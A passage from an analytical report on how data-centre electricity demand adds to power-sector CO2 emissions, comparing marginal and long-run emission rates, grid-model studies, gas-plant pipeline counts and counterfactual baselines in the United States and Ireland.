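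That trend has since reversed. Panico, Burlinson and Grossi (2026), in *State-dependent marginal emission factors with autoregressive components*, analysed hourly American data from 2019 to 2025 and found that marginal rates fell with every method they tried. Their rates cover only increases in fossil-fuel output, so they leave out hours when wind or hydropower would meet new demand. But in a separate regression on demand itself, coal's share of the response also fell sharply. The average rate stayed below the marginal rate throughout, so attributing emissions to a new load at the national average rate would still understate its short-run effect.

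Coal plants can generate more power overall even as they supply a smaller share of the hourly response to changes in demand. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that American greenhouse gas emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025, as reported in Latitude Media's *US emissions jumped in 2025 as more coal met power demand*. Utilities burned more coal partly to supply commercial buildings, including data centres and cryptocurrency mines. A regression on hourly changes could miss much of this increase in coal use, because its monthly constants absorb steady growth in demand.

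### Can anyone check a marginal rate?

Electricity Maps and WattTime both sell emissions data, so each has a commercial interest in this question. WattTime, a non-profit, specialises in marginal rates. Electricity Maps worked with marginal rates for almost a decade and stopped offering them in 2024, according to *From power markets to reality*, an article Corradi wrote for the company. The company's documentation, *About marginal emissions*, gives the year as 2025. Electricity Maps now recommends average rates that trace power flows between regions.

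Olivier Corradi argues that there is no single marginal power plant that responds when demand rises. A data centre's supplier usually expects the load and buys power in advance, perhaps through long-term contracts, the day-ahead market and a market closer to delivery. Each market has its own marginal plant. If demand then jumps within seconds, most coal and gas plants are too slow to respond, so the grid operator draws on batteries and other reserves, or on large customers who have agreed to cut their use. The operator may also order plants to produce more or less power to relieve a congested line. Bids are anonymous in many markets, so outsiders can only guess which plant was marginal.

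Grid operators share some of these doubts. 50Hertz, which runs part of the German grid, told the company that it is "never possible to find out retrospectively whether the signal is correct". PJM publishes marginal rates but doesn't guarantee their accuracy. Corradi compared four sources of marginal rates for PJM at 10 a.m. on 5 January 2024 and found that they differed even on whether extra demand would raise or lower emissions. Either is possible, as the triangle shows, but the same load can't do both at the same moment, so at least one source was wrong.

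Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, add that a marginal emissions rate doesn't show how much power is available at that rate, so a data centre operator who sees a rate of zero can't tell whether the data centre will use up the surplus. They also describe a night when demand falls short of the forecast and a coal plant can't cut its output fast enough. Using the excess power would burn no extra fuel, yet the marginal rate stays high. They would prefer grid operators to publish the amount of excess power instead, as California already does for curtailed renewables.

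Storage makes it harder to identify which plant responds. Suppose a data centre draws an extra megawatt-hour at 7 p.m. and a battery supplies it. No plant burns extra fuel at 7 p.m., but the battery has to recharge later. If it loses 15% of the energy it takes in, replacing that megawatt-hour takes about 1.18 MWh. Recharging with surplus solar power at noon the next day adds no emissions. Recharging overnight from a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour adds 0.47 tonnes. A marginal emissions rate for 7 p.m. therefore has to include a forecast of when the battery will recharge.

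WattTime concedes the basic point. Wiesner and Kao quote its own statement that "Marginal emissions are not directly measurable". Its case is that the question remains whether or not anyone can measure the answer. In *The emissions risks of AI data center buildout* (Fassett, 2025), written for WattTime, the argument is that one or more existing plants must ramp up when a new data centre connects, and that developers can still choose where to build. The article estimates the emissions that a 100 MW site running at 95% of capacity would add in four places:

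| Location | Added emissions (tonnes of CO2 a year) | Implied marginal rate (tonnes per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 463,000 | 0.56 |
| Texas | 386,000 | 0.46 |
| Kansas | 358,000 | 0.43 |
| Northern California | 309,000 | 0.37 |

The critics are right about real-time signals. If four suppliers can't agree on whether the marginal rate at 10 a.m. is positive or negative, a data centre shouldn't reschedule its work based on one supplier's figure. But several of the objections apply to the idea of a single marginal plant, which the definition of added emissions doesn't require. If five plants and a battery respond together, the added emissions are the sum of their changes. In Wiesner and Kao's coal example, the true marginal rate is zero, and the error is assigning the coal plant's emissions to power it would have produced anyway. Wiesner and Kao accept that average rates hide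 how grids operate and that there is "a clear need for marginal metrics".

Average emission rates are easier to verify, but they don't show how an extra load changes emissions. Annual marginal rates are less erratic than hourly ones. Holland and colleagues' regression gave 0.59 tonnes per megawatt-hour for the country in 2019, and WattTime's figures for its four sites are between 0.37 and 0.56. These estimates cover different places and years, so their rough agreement doesn't prove they are accurate, but it is consistent with gas plants supplying most of the extra power and coal plants supplying some.

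In a Columbia University master's thesis, *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, Choi (2026) tried to observe the response directly by comparing power plants near two Google data centres with similar plants farther away, during the months when Google was probably training large AI models there. Nearby coal plants emitted much more than the comparison predicted, about 0.8 million tonnes more over roughly four months in the Oklahoma case. At 1 tonne per megawatt-hour, it would take an average load of about 280 MW to explain that increase. Google trained PaLM, one of the two models, on 6,144 chips, which would draw only about 6 MW even at a generous estimate of 1 kW each. Choi also had to infer where and when the training took place, and only two coal plants counted as nearby. Something else probably caused most of the increase, and the thesis mainly illustrates how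 hard it is to find one data centre's effect in power plant records.

### A load that runs for decades

Short-run emission rates assume that the set of power plants stays the same. Holland and colleagues applied such a rate, 0.59 tonnes per megawatt-hour, to the electric cars that Americans might buy by 2030. Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues objected in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions* (2022) that this left out the plants companies would build in response to the extra demand, many of them wind and solar. When they included those plants, they got a rate of 0.29 to 0.34. For a 100 MW data centre running at 95% of capacity, the first rate would mean about 490,000 tonnes a year and the second 240,000 to 280,000.

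Forecasting short-run rates for every year of a data centre's life and adding them up leaves out the data centre's possible effect on which plants get built, as Gagnon and Cole (2022) point out in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*. Each year's rate describes how that year's plants would respond to a little more demand, but some of those plants might not exist without the data centre.

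The lower figures also have a weakness, because they depend on projections of what companies will build. Holland's team made this criticism in the subtitle of *Reply to Gagnon et al* (2022), "Short-run estimates vs. long-run conjectures". The projections date from 2021, and federal policy has since turned against renewable energy, so new demand may now lead companies to build less wind and solar power than Gagnon's team assumed.

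A short-run rate is the right kind of estimate when the operator of an existing data centre is deciding whether to move a job to another hour or site, provided the signal is good enough. It also suits the first months or years of a new site, before anyone has had time to build a plant in response. How long that period lasts depends on how quickly new plants can connect to the grid. Over twenty or thirty years, the short-run rate covers only the beginning, so an estimate of total added emissions has to include emissions from plants that companies build or keep open because of the demand.

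## What is built or kept open because of data-centre demand?

In the United States, lasting demand from data centres leads companies to build gas plants, solar farms and wind farms, and to keep running coal plants that would otherwise have closed or stood idle more often. The most complete grid-model study estimates that growth in data centres will raise American power-sector emissions by 229 to 342 million tonnes, or 19% to 29%, in 2035. Published figures of around 600 million tonnes come from adding up announced gas plants as if developers will build nearly all of them and run most at full output.

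### How a forecast becomes a power plant

A data centre that will draw 100 MW for twenty years affects power companies' plans before it uses any electricity. In much of the United States, a monopoly utility must show regulators that it can meet its highest forecast demand plus a reserve. When the forecast rises, the utility proposes new plants or delays closing old ones. In regions with competitive markets, private owners base these decisions on expected prices, and extra demand raises the income of a plant that was close to shutting down.

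Because both routes depend on forecasts, a company can build a plant for a data centre that never opens. *Data Center Power Play*, a Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) study by Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues (2026), points out that utilities earn a guaranteed return on their investments, which gives them an incentive to overestimate demand. An unneeded gas plant raises customers' bills, but it emits CO2 only when it runs.

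The climate effect depends on what the utility builds or keeps open. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 1 GW, or 8.76 TWh a year. If a new gas plant supplies all of it, emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the data centre adds 3.5 million tonnes a year. If the utility builds 2 GW of solar panels that average a quarter of their full output, they generate half of that electricity over the year. With gas supplying the other half, the data centre adds about 1.75 million tonnes. If the utility keeps open a coal plant it was about to close, the data centre adds nearly 9 million.

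### Running the same grid twice

Analysts estimate these effects with *capacity-expansion models*, which find the cheapest set of power plants for a region over several decades. The analyst enters forecasts of demand, fuel prices and construction costs, along with policies such as tax credits. For each period, the model calculates what to build, what to retire and how much to run each plant so that supply meets demand with a reserve. To estimate what data centres add, the analyst runs the model with and without their demand, keeping all other inputs the same, and subtracts the second total from the first.

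Dividing the result by the extra electricity gives what Gagnon and Cole call the *long-run marginal emission rate*. Like a short-run rate, it covers existing plants that run harder, but it also covers plants that open or close because of the load. The rate changes over the years as plants open and close, so calculating the emissions of a long-lived load requires either yearly rates or an average over the load's lifetime.

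Subtracting one run from the other also removes some of the model's errors. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play appendix* (2026), the study's demand forecasts come partly from a projection that still included the clean-energy tax credits of 2022, which Congress has since cut back. The forecast for demand outside data centres may therefore be too high, but both runs use the same forecast, so the error mostly cancels. An error in the cost of new solar farms would not cancel, because it affects which plants the model adds for the data centres.

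### A shortcut with two rates

Expansion models take time and expertise to run, so carbon-accounting rules offer a simpler calculation. It combines the rate for existing plants that respond at once with the rate for plants that companies later add or retire:

combined rate = w × operating-margin rate + (1 − w) × build-margin rate

The weight *w* is a number between 0 and 1. A 100 MW data centre running at 80% load uses 700,800 MWh a year. Suppose the operating-margin rate is 0.45 tonnes per MWh, roughly that of gas plants with a little coal, and the build-margin rate is 0.20, as in the example with half solar and half gas. With *w* at 0.5, the combined rate is 0.325, and the data centre adds about 228,000 tonnes a year.

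| Weight on the operating margin (*w*) | Combined rate (tonnes per MWh) | Added emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 315,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 | 272,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 228,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 184,000 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 140,000 |

Existing rules set different values for the weight, *w*. The GHG Protocol's consultation paper compares several rules that were designed for projects such as wind farms but also work, by analogy, for a new load. A United Nations scheme that credited clean-energy projects in developing countries set *w* at 0.5 for most projects in their first seven to ten years and at 0.25 after that. The GHG Protocol's own older guidelines set *w* at 1 where a grid has plenty of spare capacity, and at 0 where it is chronically short of capacity or where the project supplies firm power, meaning power available whenever the grid needs it. A data centre draws power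 in nearly every hour, including the peak, so its *w* would be 0 under the firm-power rule.

Some members of the GHG Protocol's working group suggested basing *w* on the planning process. If planners had not expected the project, *w* would be 1 for the first five years and 0 after that. If they had expected it, *w* would be 0 from the start. Over twenty years, the example data centre would add an average of 184,000 tonnes a year in the first case and 140,000 in the second.

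The build-margin rate can matter more than the weight. One method estimates it by averaging the emission rates of plants that companies have built recently. Wind, solar and batteries made up 93% of the capacity due to join the American grid in 2025, according to Clemmer and colleagues, so this method gives a rate close to zero. With *w* at 0.5, the example data centre would add about 158,000 tonnes a year. If companies meet the load with new gas plants at 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it adds 298,000. If they keep a coal plant open at 0.91, it adds 477,000. Averaging recent plants also has a logical weakness, because companies may have built them for reasons unrelated to demand, such as an expiring tax credit.

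### What the grid models find

Clemmer and colleagues used ReEDS, a public capacity-expansion model from a US national laboratory. In their comparison case, "No Demand Growth", existing data centres keep running but data-centre electricity use does not grow. The results therefore cover growth in data centres of every kind, with no separate figure for AI, and exclude the electricity AI already uses. Data-centre capacity rises from 31 GW in 2023 to 78 GW in 2030 in the middle case, and to 104 GW in the high case. The team assumed that companies would build half of the announced capacity and take up to five years to fill it.

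Under the federal policies in force after July 2025, the middle case adds 229 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035 and the high case adds 342 million. In the middle case, gas and coal plants supply more than 60% of the extra electricity that year, and wind and solar supply nearly 40%.

In the middle case, total power-sector emissions are only 1% higher in 2035 than in 2026. Without data-centre growth, they would fall by about 15%, so comparing the two years alone understates the effect of data centres.

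The estimate that data centres add 229 million tonnes depends heavily on policy, because it is for a scenario without the tax credits. When the team restored the credits in the model, gas and coal plants supplied nearly half of the extra electricity until 2032, but wind and solar then met almost all further growth.

UCS campaigns for clean-energy policy, but the omissions in its model do not all bias the results the same way. Clemmer and colleagues left out the shortage of gas turbines, which would probably reduce new gas power, and recent federal obstacles to wind and solar, which would probably increase it. Their model also cannot represent a technology company that pays above the market price for nuclear power or builds its own gas plant.

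*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues at Rhodium Group, 2026) makes a narrower comparison, between fast and somewhat slower growth in data-centre demand. Data centres use 14% of American power generation in 2030 and 18% in 2035 in the fast case, compared with 10% and 12% in the slow case. Data-centre demand nearly doubles by 2030 even in the slow case, so the difference between the cases shows only what the extra growth in the fast case adds.

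In their results, the effect of the extra demand shifts from the operating margin to the build margin. By 2030 it brings almost no new plants, because grid connections, turbines and permits all take years. Existing gas and coal plants supply 55% to 85% of the extra electricity. By 2035 companies have had time to build, and what they build depends on prices. If clean technology is cheap and gas is expensive, the extra demand more than doubles solar capacity additions, and power-sector emissions are 6% higher than in the slow case. If gas is cheap, gas plants dominate and emissions are 13% higher.

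Carter and colleagues do not state long-run rates of emissions per added megawatt-hour, but their results imply them. If the country generates about 4,700 TWh in 2030 and 5,000 TWh in 2035 in the slow case, the fast case needs roughly 220 TWh more in 2030 and 370 TWh more in 2035. The range of power-sector emissions moves up by about 120 million tonnes in 2030, or about 0.55 tonnes per added megawatt-hour. In 2035 the increase is 61 to 148 million tonnes, or 0.17 to 0.40 tonnes per added megawatt-hour. The earlier estimate by Gagnon and colleagues, 0.29 to 0.34 tonnes, falls inside the 2035 range.

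Carter and colleagues also report that in the slow case new clean plants meet all of the growth in American demand to 2030 and replace much of the coal power that retires. Comparison with their faster case shows that companies build nearly the same clean plants by 2030 whether data-centre demand is high or low, and that when it is lower, those plants displace more coal and gas. A defender of AI would therefore be wrong to cite the slow case as evidence that data centres run on new clean power.

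Both studies depend on an uncertain forecast of demand. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, projects in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030. Other results are not far from the UCS range. *New US Data Centers Projected to Emit More Carbon* (Roston and Raimonde, 2026) mentions a June 2026 journal article that projects a 28% rise in power-sector emissions. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure of 24 to 44 million tonnes a year for the United States, but it counts only AI servers.

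### Adding up the announced gas plants

Other projections start from lists of proposed power plants. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), an Environmental Integrity Project report, identifies 74 gas plants that developers plan to dedicate to data centres. Together they would have 143 GW of capacity and could emit 662 million US short tons (about 600 million tonnes) of greenhouse gases a year.

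The figure is a ceiling. It includes every plant on the list for which Bird and colleagues could estimate emissions, although the developers of 43 had not yet applied for an air permit. For plants with permit records, the team used the maximum legal emissions. For the others, it assumed full output all year and, unless the developer had said otherwise, the least efficient type of turbine. At full output, 143 GW of plants would generate about 1,250 TWh a year, more than two and a half times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. The report cites a forecast that American data centres will need 106 GW in 2035, less than these plants alone could supply.

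Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, estimated emissions of 318 million tonnes a year, using a longer list of 99 plants but assuming that they would run at rates standard for the industry. Nelder (2026), in *Data Center Emissions*, puts the capacity of those plants at 126 GW and quotes the Bloomberg analysis's estimate that emissions could rise by as much as a third, instead of 20%, if the plants ran at full capacity. The assumed running time therefore explains much of the gap between 318 and 600 million. Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure* reports the counter-argument that data centres draw power more steadily than other customers, so their plants may come closer to the permitted maximum.

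Nelder also calculates that the 662 million tons equal 45% of what the American power industry emitted in 2025, which was 1,485 million tonnes. But the 662 million is in short tons and the 1,485 million is in metric tons, so the correct share is about 40%. The chart at the top of Nelder's article comes from a 2026 study by Will Alpine and colleagues, which is not the source of the 662 million figure. According to Common Dreams, that study models a different effect, the extra emissions that follow when AI makes oil and gas extraction more productive.

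The highest projection, about 618 million tonnes by 2030, comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution* by the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The report adds three amounts, in short tons: 170 million from data centres that buy power from utilities, nearly 180 million from the twelve most polluting sites with their own gas plants, and 331 million from all other sites with their own gas plants. For the utility share, the group assumed that 40% of the power from more than 550 planned gas plants will go to data centres.

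Roston and Raimonde report this as a rise of about 42%, which is relative to the 1,485 million tonnes that the power sector emitted in 2025. The same 618 million tonnes is about a tenth of the country's total greenhouse gas emissions.

The 42% is also an increase over 2025, not over a 2030 in which data centres had stopped growing. The Sierra Club in effect adds 618 million tonnes to the 2025 total, which assumes that emissions from the rest of the power sector would stay the same. If emissions would have fallen to 1,100 million tonnes by 2030 without data-centre growth, adding 618 million would put them 56% above that alternative but only 16% above 2025.

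| Estimate | Comparison case | Projects included | Plants that serve them | Added emissions (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmer and colleagues | Same year, no growth in data centres | Half of announced capacity | Cheapest mix, over 60% gas and coal in the middle case | 229–342 in 2035 |
| Carter and colleagues | Same year, slower growth | No project list; demand grows 25–30% faster | Cheapest mix, with limits on new supply | 61–148 in 2035 |
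| Day and Chediak | None; total from the plants | All 99 | On-site gas at standard output | 318 |
| Bird and colleagues | None; total from the plants | Nearly all of 74 | On-site gas at maximum output | about 600 |
| Sierra Club | 2025 | All on-site projects, plus 40% of power from planned utility gas plants | Gas | 618 by 2030 |

The two largest totals are not credible as forecasts for 2030. The Sierra Club's twelve most polluting sites alone would need over 45 GW of gas plants, more than the whole country has built since 2019, and Clemmer and colleagues report waits of up to seven years for turbines. Developers also propose the same data centre in several places while seeking the best terms, which Nelder says has produced many "phantom projects". The title of the Sierra Club's *Fools Gold* (2025) refers to 700 GW of data centres "knocking", but the observers it cites expected something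 over 100 GW to be running by 2030. Jeremy Fisher, the Sierra Club's principal adviser for climate and energy, complained in As You Sow's *New Report Finds Data Center Demand Overstated* that utilities were using "speculative data center requests" to justify too many gas plants. That complaint is hard to reconcile with counting nearly the whole pipeline as future emissions.

The lists do show what developers are planning, and they keep growing. Tech Newsday, citing Global Energy Monitor, puts on-site gas capacity in development for data centres at 4 GW in early 2024 and nearly 100 GW at the start of 2026. Nelder reports that the group's count had reached 189 GW by August. In November the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health warned of "hundreds of millions of tons" of emissions from gas-powered data centres (Feldscher, 2026, *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI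 data centers*), the same order of magnitude as all the pipeline counts. Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction Will Output As Much* reports a smaller but firmer Financial Times estimate of 101.5 million tons a year from the 60 largest data centres that leading technology companies already have under construction.

The Center for Biological Diversity's *AI Data Center Boom Threatens U.S. Climate Goals* says that data centres could account for 44% of the power-sector emissions allowable under the American climate target for 2035. That figure is a share of a carbon budget, so it is not comparable with the 19% to 29% that Clemmer and colleagues found.

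### Gas plants on site

Attributed and added emissions are nearly the same when a data centre has its own gas plant. All of the plant's emissions are attributed to the data centre because the plant serves nobody else, and it would not run without the data centre. The example data centre, which uses 700,800 MWh a year, would add about 273,000 tonnes a year with an efficient combined-cycle plant, which recovers waste heat to generate more power. It would add 311,000 tonnes with gas engines and 420,000 with simple turbines, at the emission rates that Bird and colleagues use. They found that simple turbines are the most common choice in recent permits.

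Some effects beyond the site keep the two figures from matching exactly. Bird and colleagues note that on-site plants compete with other buyers for natural gas and turbines. If the extra demand raises gas prices, utilities elsewhere may burn more coal, and the data centre then adds more than its own plant emits. If the data centre takes a turbine that a utility would otherwise have bought, it may add less, because the utility might build solar panels and batteries instead, or it may add more, because the utility might keep an old coal plant open. The estimate by Bird and colleagues also leaves out leaks from new wells and pipelines, which add to the total.

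Some of the plants are temporary, because developers want power before the grid can connect their data centres. *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (McClintock, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), another Rhodium Group study, scores such choices from −10 to 10 by how much they slow down or speed up the shift to clean energy. Permanent on-site gas scores −9.0, and seven years of gas followed by a grid connection scores −3.3. An off-grid site that gets 95% of its power from clean sources, with gas as a backup, scores 3.4. An ordinary grid connection scores 0 only because it is the study's default for comparison, and it still adds emissions if gas and coal plants supply the power.

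The right comparison therefore depends on the decision being made. If a developer will build the data centre in any case, choosing simple turbines over the grid adds 192,000 tonnes of emissions in the running example (420,000 minus 228,000). If a local council is deciding whether to allow the data centre at all, approving it adds the full 420,000 tonnes, provided that the developer would not otherwise build it somewhere else.

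### Coal plants that stay open

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, is the clearest case of delayed plant retirements linked to them. State law requires fossil-fuel plants to retire. But according to Laura Gonzalez Guerrero of the advocacy group Clean Virginia, in the National Academies' *Sustainability Analysis of Data Centers* (2025), the state's main utility, Dominion Energy, has claimed that it can meet the coming load only by delaying retirements and generating more power from gas. Data centres already accounted for a little over 20% of load and were projected to account for 55% in 2039.

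On those figures, data centres account for most of the growth in Virginia's demand, so they are plausibly the main cause of any delay there. Dominion may still have alternatives. Guerrero argues that utilities earn more by building plants than by managing demand, and that they seldom consider in their plans how much data centres could cut their electricity use at peak times.

Elsewhere, the effect of data-centre demand is harder to separate from that of policy. Clemmer and colleagues cite a review of 75 utilities' plans, many of which gave data-centre growth as a reason to delay coal retirements or build gas plants. But in May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the federal Department of Energy ordered it to stay open, citing a risk of power shortages, and it has renewed the order since. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* says that states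 are keeping coal plants open "solely for data center use", which is too strong as a general claim.

Coal plants can also add emissions by running more, even if their closing dates don't change. American coal generation rose by 13% in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025* (2026), an article on Rhodium Group's annual estimate. Citing the same estimate, the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, reports that power-sector emissions rose by 3.8% and that higher gas prices helped push utilities towards coal. A cold winter also raised energy use, though mainly of fuel burned to heat buildings.

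By a rough calculation, data centres were a substantial cause of the 2025 increase but probably not the main one. The 3.8% rise was about 54 million tonnes. If American data centres' electricity use grew at the worldwide pace of 17%, they used about 36 TWh more than in 2024. At marginal emission rates of 0.4 to 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that would have added 14 to 22 million tonnes, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the increase.

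### New solar and nuclear plants

Data-centre companies also bring clean plants onto the grid. Carter and colleagues cite an industry count showing that corporate buyers of all kinds contracted for about 130 GW of clean power between 2014 and 2025. They think some of the clean capacity they project probably results directly from purchases by data-centre companies, though a contract alone cannot prove that.

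For the next few years, policy explains the pace of solar construction better than data centres do. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects a surge of clean generation in the late 2020s in every scenario, while the most important tax credits are being phased out. A developer who has to start or finish a project by a deadline to get the credits will hurry whether or not a data centre opens nearby. Carter and colleagues' finding that faster demand growth hardly changes what companies build by 2030 is consistent with this. In the 2030s, data-centre demand could lead to far more solar power, but only if solar can compete with gas on price without the credits.

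The link to data centres is stronger for some nuclear plants. Under current policies, the model that Clemmer and colleagues used adds no new nuclear capacity before 2050 because other sources are cheaper, so ordinary market forces are unlikely to explain why a company would pay extra to restart a reactor. In 2024 the power company Constellation decided to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which it had closed in 2019 for financial reasons, after Microsoft agreed to buy the output for twenty years. Public policy explains the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan better than data centres do, because the plant's owner relied on a large federal loan and had agreed to sell the power to rural electricity cooperatives.

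The Three Mile Island reactor has a capacity of about 835 MW. Running 90% of the time, it would generate 6.6 TWh a year, less than 3% of what American data centres used in 2025.

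## What would have happened without the data centre?

For the same annual electricity use, a data centre can add 630,720 tonnes of CO2 a year, add nothing, or lower emissions by 210,240 tonnes a year, depending on the baseline. Where gas plants meet new demand, the evidence best supports the simplest baseline, in which those plants would have burned less gas without the data centre. The other baselines depend on harder-to-verify claims about relocation, other customers or the law.

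### Five baselines

Arguments about data centres mostly use one of five baselines, and each needs its own assumption:

- Nothing else changes. The plants that respond to the data centre would have produced less, and nobody else would have acted differently.
- The developer builds in another region. The demand for computing exists anyway, and a refusal only moves it.
- The data centre's clean power would have displaced fossil power. The same wind or solar farms exist in both worlds, and some coal or gas plant would have cut its output.
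- Other customers would have used the electricity. The data centre prices them out or takes grid capacity they wanted.
- The law caps emissions. Emitters would use every permit in any case, and legislators leave the number of permits alone.

Take again the 100 MW data centre that runs at 80% load and uses 700,800 MWh a year.

| Without the data centre | Calculation | Added emissions (tonnes a year) |
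|---|---|---|
| Gas plants at 0.4 tonnes per MWh produce less | 700,800 × 0.4 | +280,320 |
| The same load runs on another grid at 0.7 | 700,800 × (0.4 − 0.7) | −210,240 |
| The wind power it takes displaces coal at 0.9 | 700,800 × 0.9 | +630,720 |
| Other emitters use the permits under a binding cap | 280,320 − 280,320 | about 0 |

The last result is true only as long as the cap holds. The baseline with other customers depends on how much of the electricity they would have used. If they would have used all of it, the power sector's emissions are the same with or without the data centre. If they would have used a tenth of it, the data centre adds 252,288 tonnes.

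### Whose wind power is it?

Ireland is a good place to test the claim that data centres take clean power from other uses, because data centres use a larger share of electricity there than anywhere else in Europe. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) measured their consumption at 1,240 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2015 and 7,663 GWh in 2025. Their share of Ireland's electricity consumption rose from 5% to 23%, while all other customers together used 8% more in 2025 than in 2015.

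Hannah Daly, professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork, compared this growth with that of wind power in a study for the campaign group Friends of the Earth Ireland. *Data centres in the context of Ireland's carbon budgets* (Daly, 2024) found that data centres had absorbed all the wind generation that Ireland added between 2017 and 2023, so fossil-fuel generation did not fall. Lee Carroll of the Sustainable Energy Authority of Ireland had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data for 2015 to 2020, when renewable generation grew by an average of 1,121 GWh a year and data-centre demand by 357 GWh, about a third as much.

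Both are right about the years they cover. Carroll counted all renewables, but only up to 2020. Data-centre demand then rose by another 3,309 GWh in the three years to 2023, almost twice its growth in the previous five.

But neither comparison shows what would have happened without the data centres. The two growth rates would be the same even if data centres had paid for every new wind farm and nobody else would have, in which case Ireland without them would have had neither the wind farms nor the demand. Daly's written test does cover this, because it is whether renewables have grown by more than they would have without data centres. She found no evidence that they had.

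The slow pace of Irish wind development supports her argument. According to the Climate Change Advisory Council's *Annual Review 2026* (2026), onshore wind capacity has grown by only about 0.16 GW a year since 2020, less than half the rate the 2025 target required. At the end of 2025, 36 onshore projects totalling 2.1 GW were waiting for a planning decision. If planning and the grid limit how many wind farms are built, removing some buyers would probably change the number very little.

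Most of that wind power would have gone to other customers, but not all of it would have displaced fossil fuel. Ireland's grid can take at most about 75% of its power from wind, solar and similar sources at any moment, and it already wasted about 10% in 2025. With a quarter less demand, it would have wasted more in windy hours.

The estimate also depends on the type of fossil plant. The figure of 630,720 tonnes applies only if a coal plant would otherwise have cut its output, and Ireland's grid stopped using coal in June 2025. Wind power there now mostly displaces gas. At gas's rate of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the displaced-wind baseline gives 280,320 tonnes, the same as the baseline in which nothing else changes. Both baselines count the same emissions, from a gas plant that would otherwise have stood idle. A critic can say that the data centre burns gas or that it takes wind power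 from others, but shouldn't add the two figures together.

Irish power-plant emissions fell by about 8.9% in 2025, to 5.7 million tonnes, even though data centres used 690 GWh more than in 2024. The Climate Change Advisory Council attributes the recent decline largely to imported electricity and the end of coal. If Irish gas plants supplied the extra 690 GWh, emissions would have fallen by about 13% without that increase in demand. Some of the power probably came from Britain instead. Irish accounts count imports as zero-emission, so some of the emissions Irish data centres add may be included in British totals.

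### Ireland's new connection rules

In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), set new terms for data centres that want a grid connection. Each data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to its maximum demand. Within six years, it must also match at least 80% of its yearly consumption with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

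In the example, with gas supplying whatever renewables don't, the data centre adds 280,320 tonnes in each of the first six years and 56,064 tonnes a year after that, an average of about 123,000 tonnes a year over twenty years. This assumes that the renewable plants wouldn't exist without the data centre. If they only replace other projects in the planning queue, the data centre adds 280,320 tonnes every year.

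Industry had told the regulator that the policy could bring in up to 5.8 GW of new data-centre capacity, close to Ireland's record peak demand of about 6 GW. *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy* (Bonserio and Daly, 2026) estimates what would happen if all of it arrived by 2040. It assumes that each site reaches 80% utilisation in its fifth year, runs entirely on fossil fuel for six years and then gets a fifth of its power from gas. In that scenario, data centres would use 38% of Ireland's electricity in 2030 and 55% in 2040, whereas the official projection is about a quarter in both years. Gas use for electricity would be twice the projected level in 2030 and five times the projected level in 2040.

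Under those assumptions, added emissions would be about 3.3 million tonnes a year once all 5.8 GW had passed the six-year mark. That is more than half of what Irish power plants emitted in 2025. The estimate depends on the 5.8 GW figure, which measures developers' interest and is not a forecast. Bonserio and Daly also fix the fuel mix of the new load in advance, so their estimate of added emissions doesn't depend on how the rest of the grid develops. This is the "nothing else changes" baseline, and a grid model could give a different answer, as one did for the United States.

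The CRU made no estimate of its own. The regulator believes it has no legal power over greenhouse gases, a position that campaign groups dispute (Daly, *Data centre expansion policy prolongs reliance on fossil fuels*, The Irish Times, 2026). The electricity industry's own association has acknowledged that further growth in data-centre demand could delay the end of fossil-fuelled power (EAI, 2025).

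### Would it go somewhere else?

Defenders of a proposed data centre often argue that it has to be built somewhere. If they are right, refusing it moves it to another grid, which can raise or lower total emissions depending on that grid's marginal rate. At a marginal rate of 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the example data centre would have caused 490,560 tonnes, so building it on the gas grid saves 210,240 tonnes. At a rate of 0.1, it would have caused 70,080 tonnes, so building it on the gas grid adds 210,240 tonnes.

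In *Data centres are a serious threat to Ireland's carbon budgets*, Daly (2024) replies to the Irish industry that Sweden's electricity is fully decarbonised and that the country has closed nuclear plants because of its surplus. The Climate Change Advisory Council gives average emission rates for 2024 of 0.226 tonnes per megawatt-hour in Ireland, 0.124 in the United Kingdom and 0.022 in France. A new load in Britain could still run on gas, but these averages make it hard to assume that a data centre turned away from Dublin would end up somewhere with dirtier electricity.

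A refusal might also mean that nobody builds the data centre at all. If *p* is the probability that it goes elsewhere, then

expected added emissions = electricity use × (local marginal rate − *p* × marginal rate elsewhere)

With 0.4 locally and 0.7 elsewhere, the added emissions are zero when *p* is about 57%. At 30%, the data centre adds 133,000 tonnes a year. A defender who relies on relocation therefore needs evidence that the move would be highly likely and that the destination would be dirtier.

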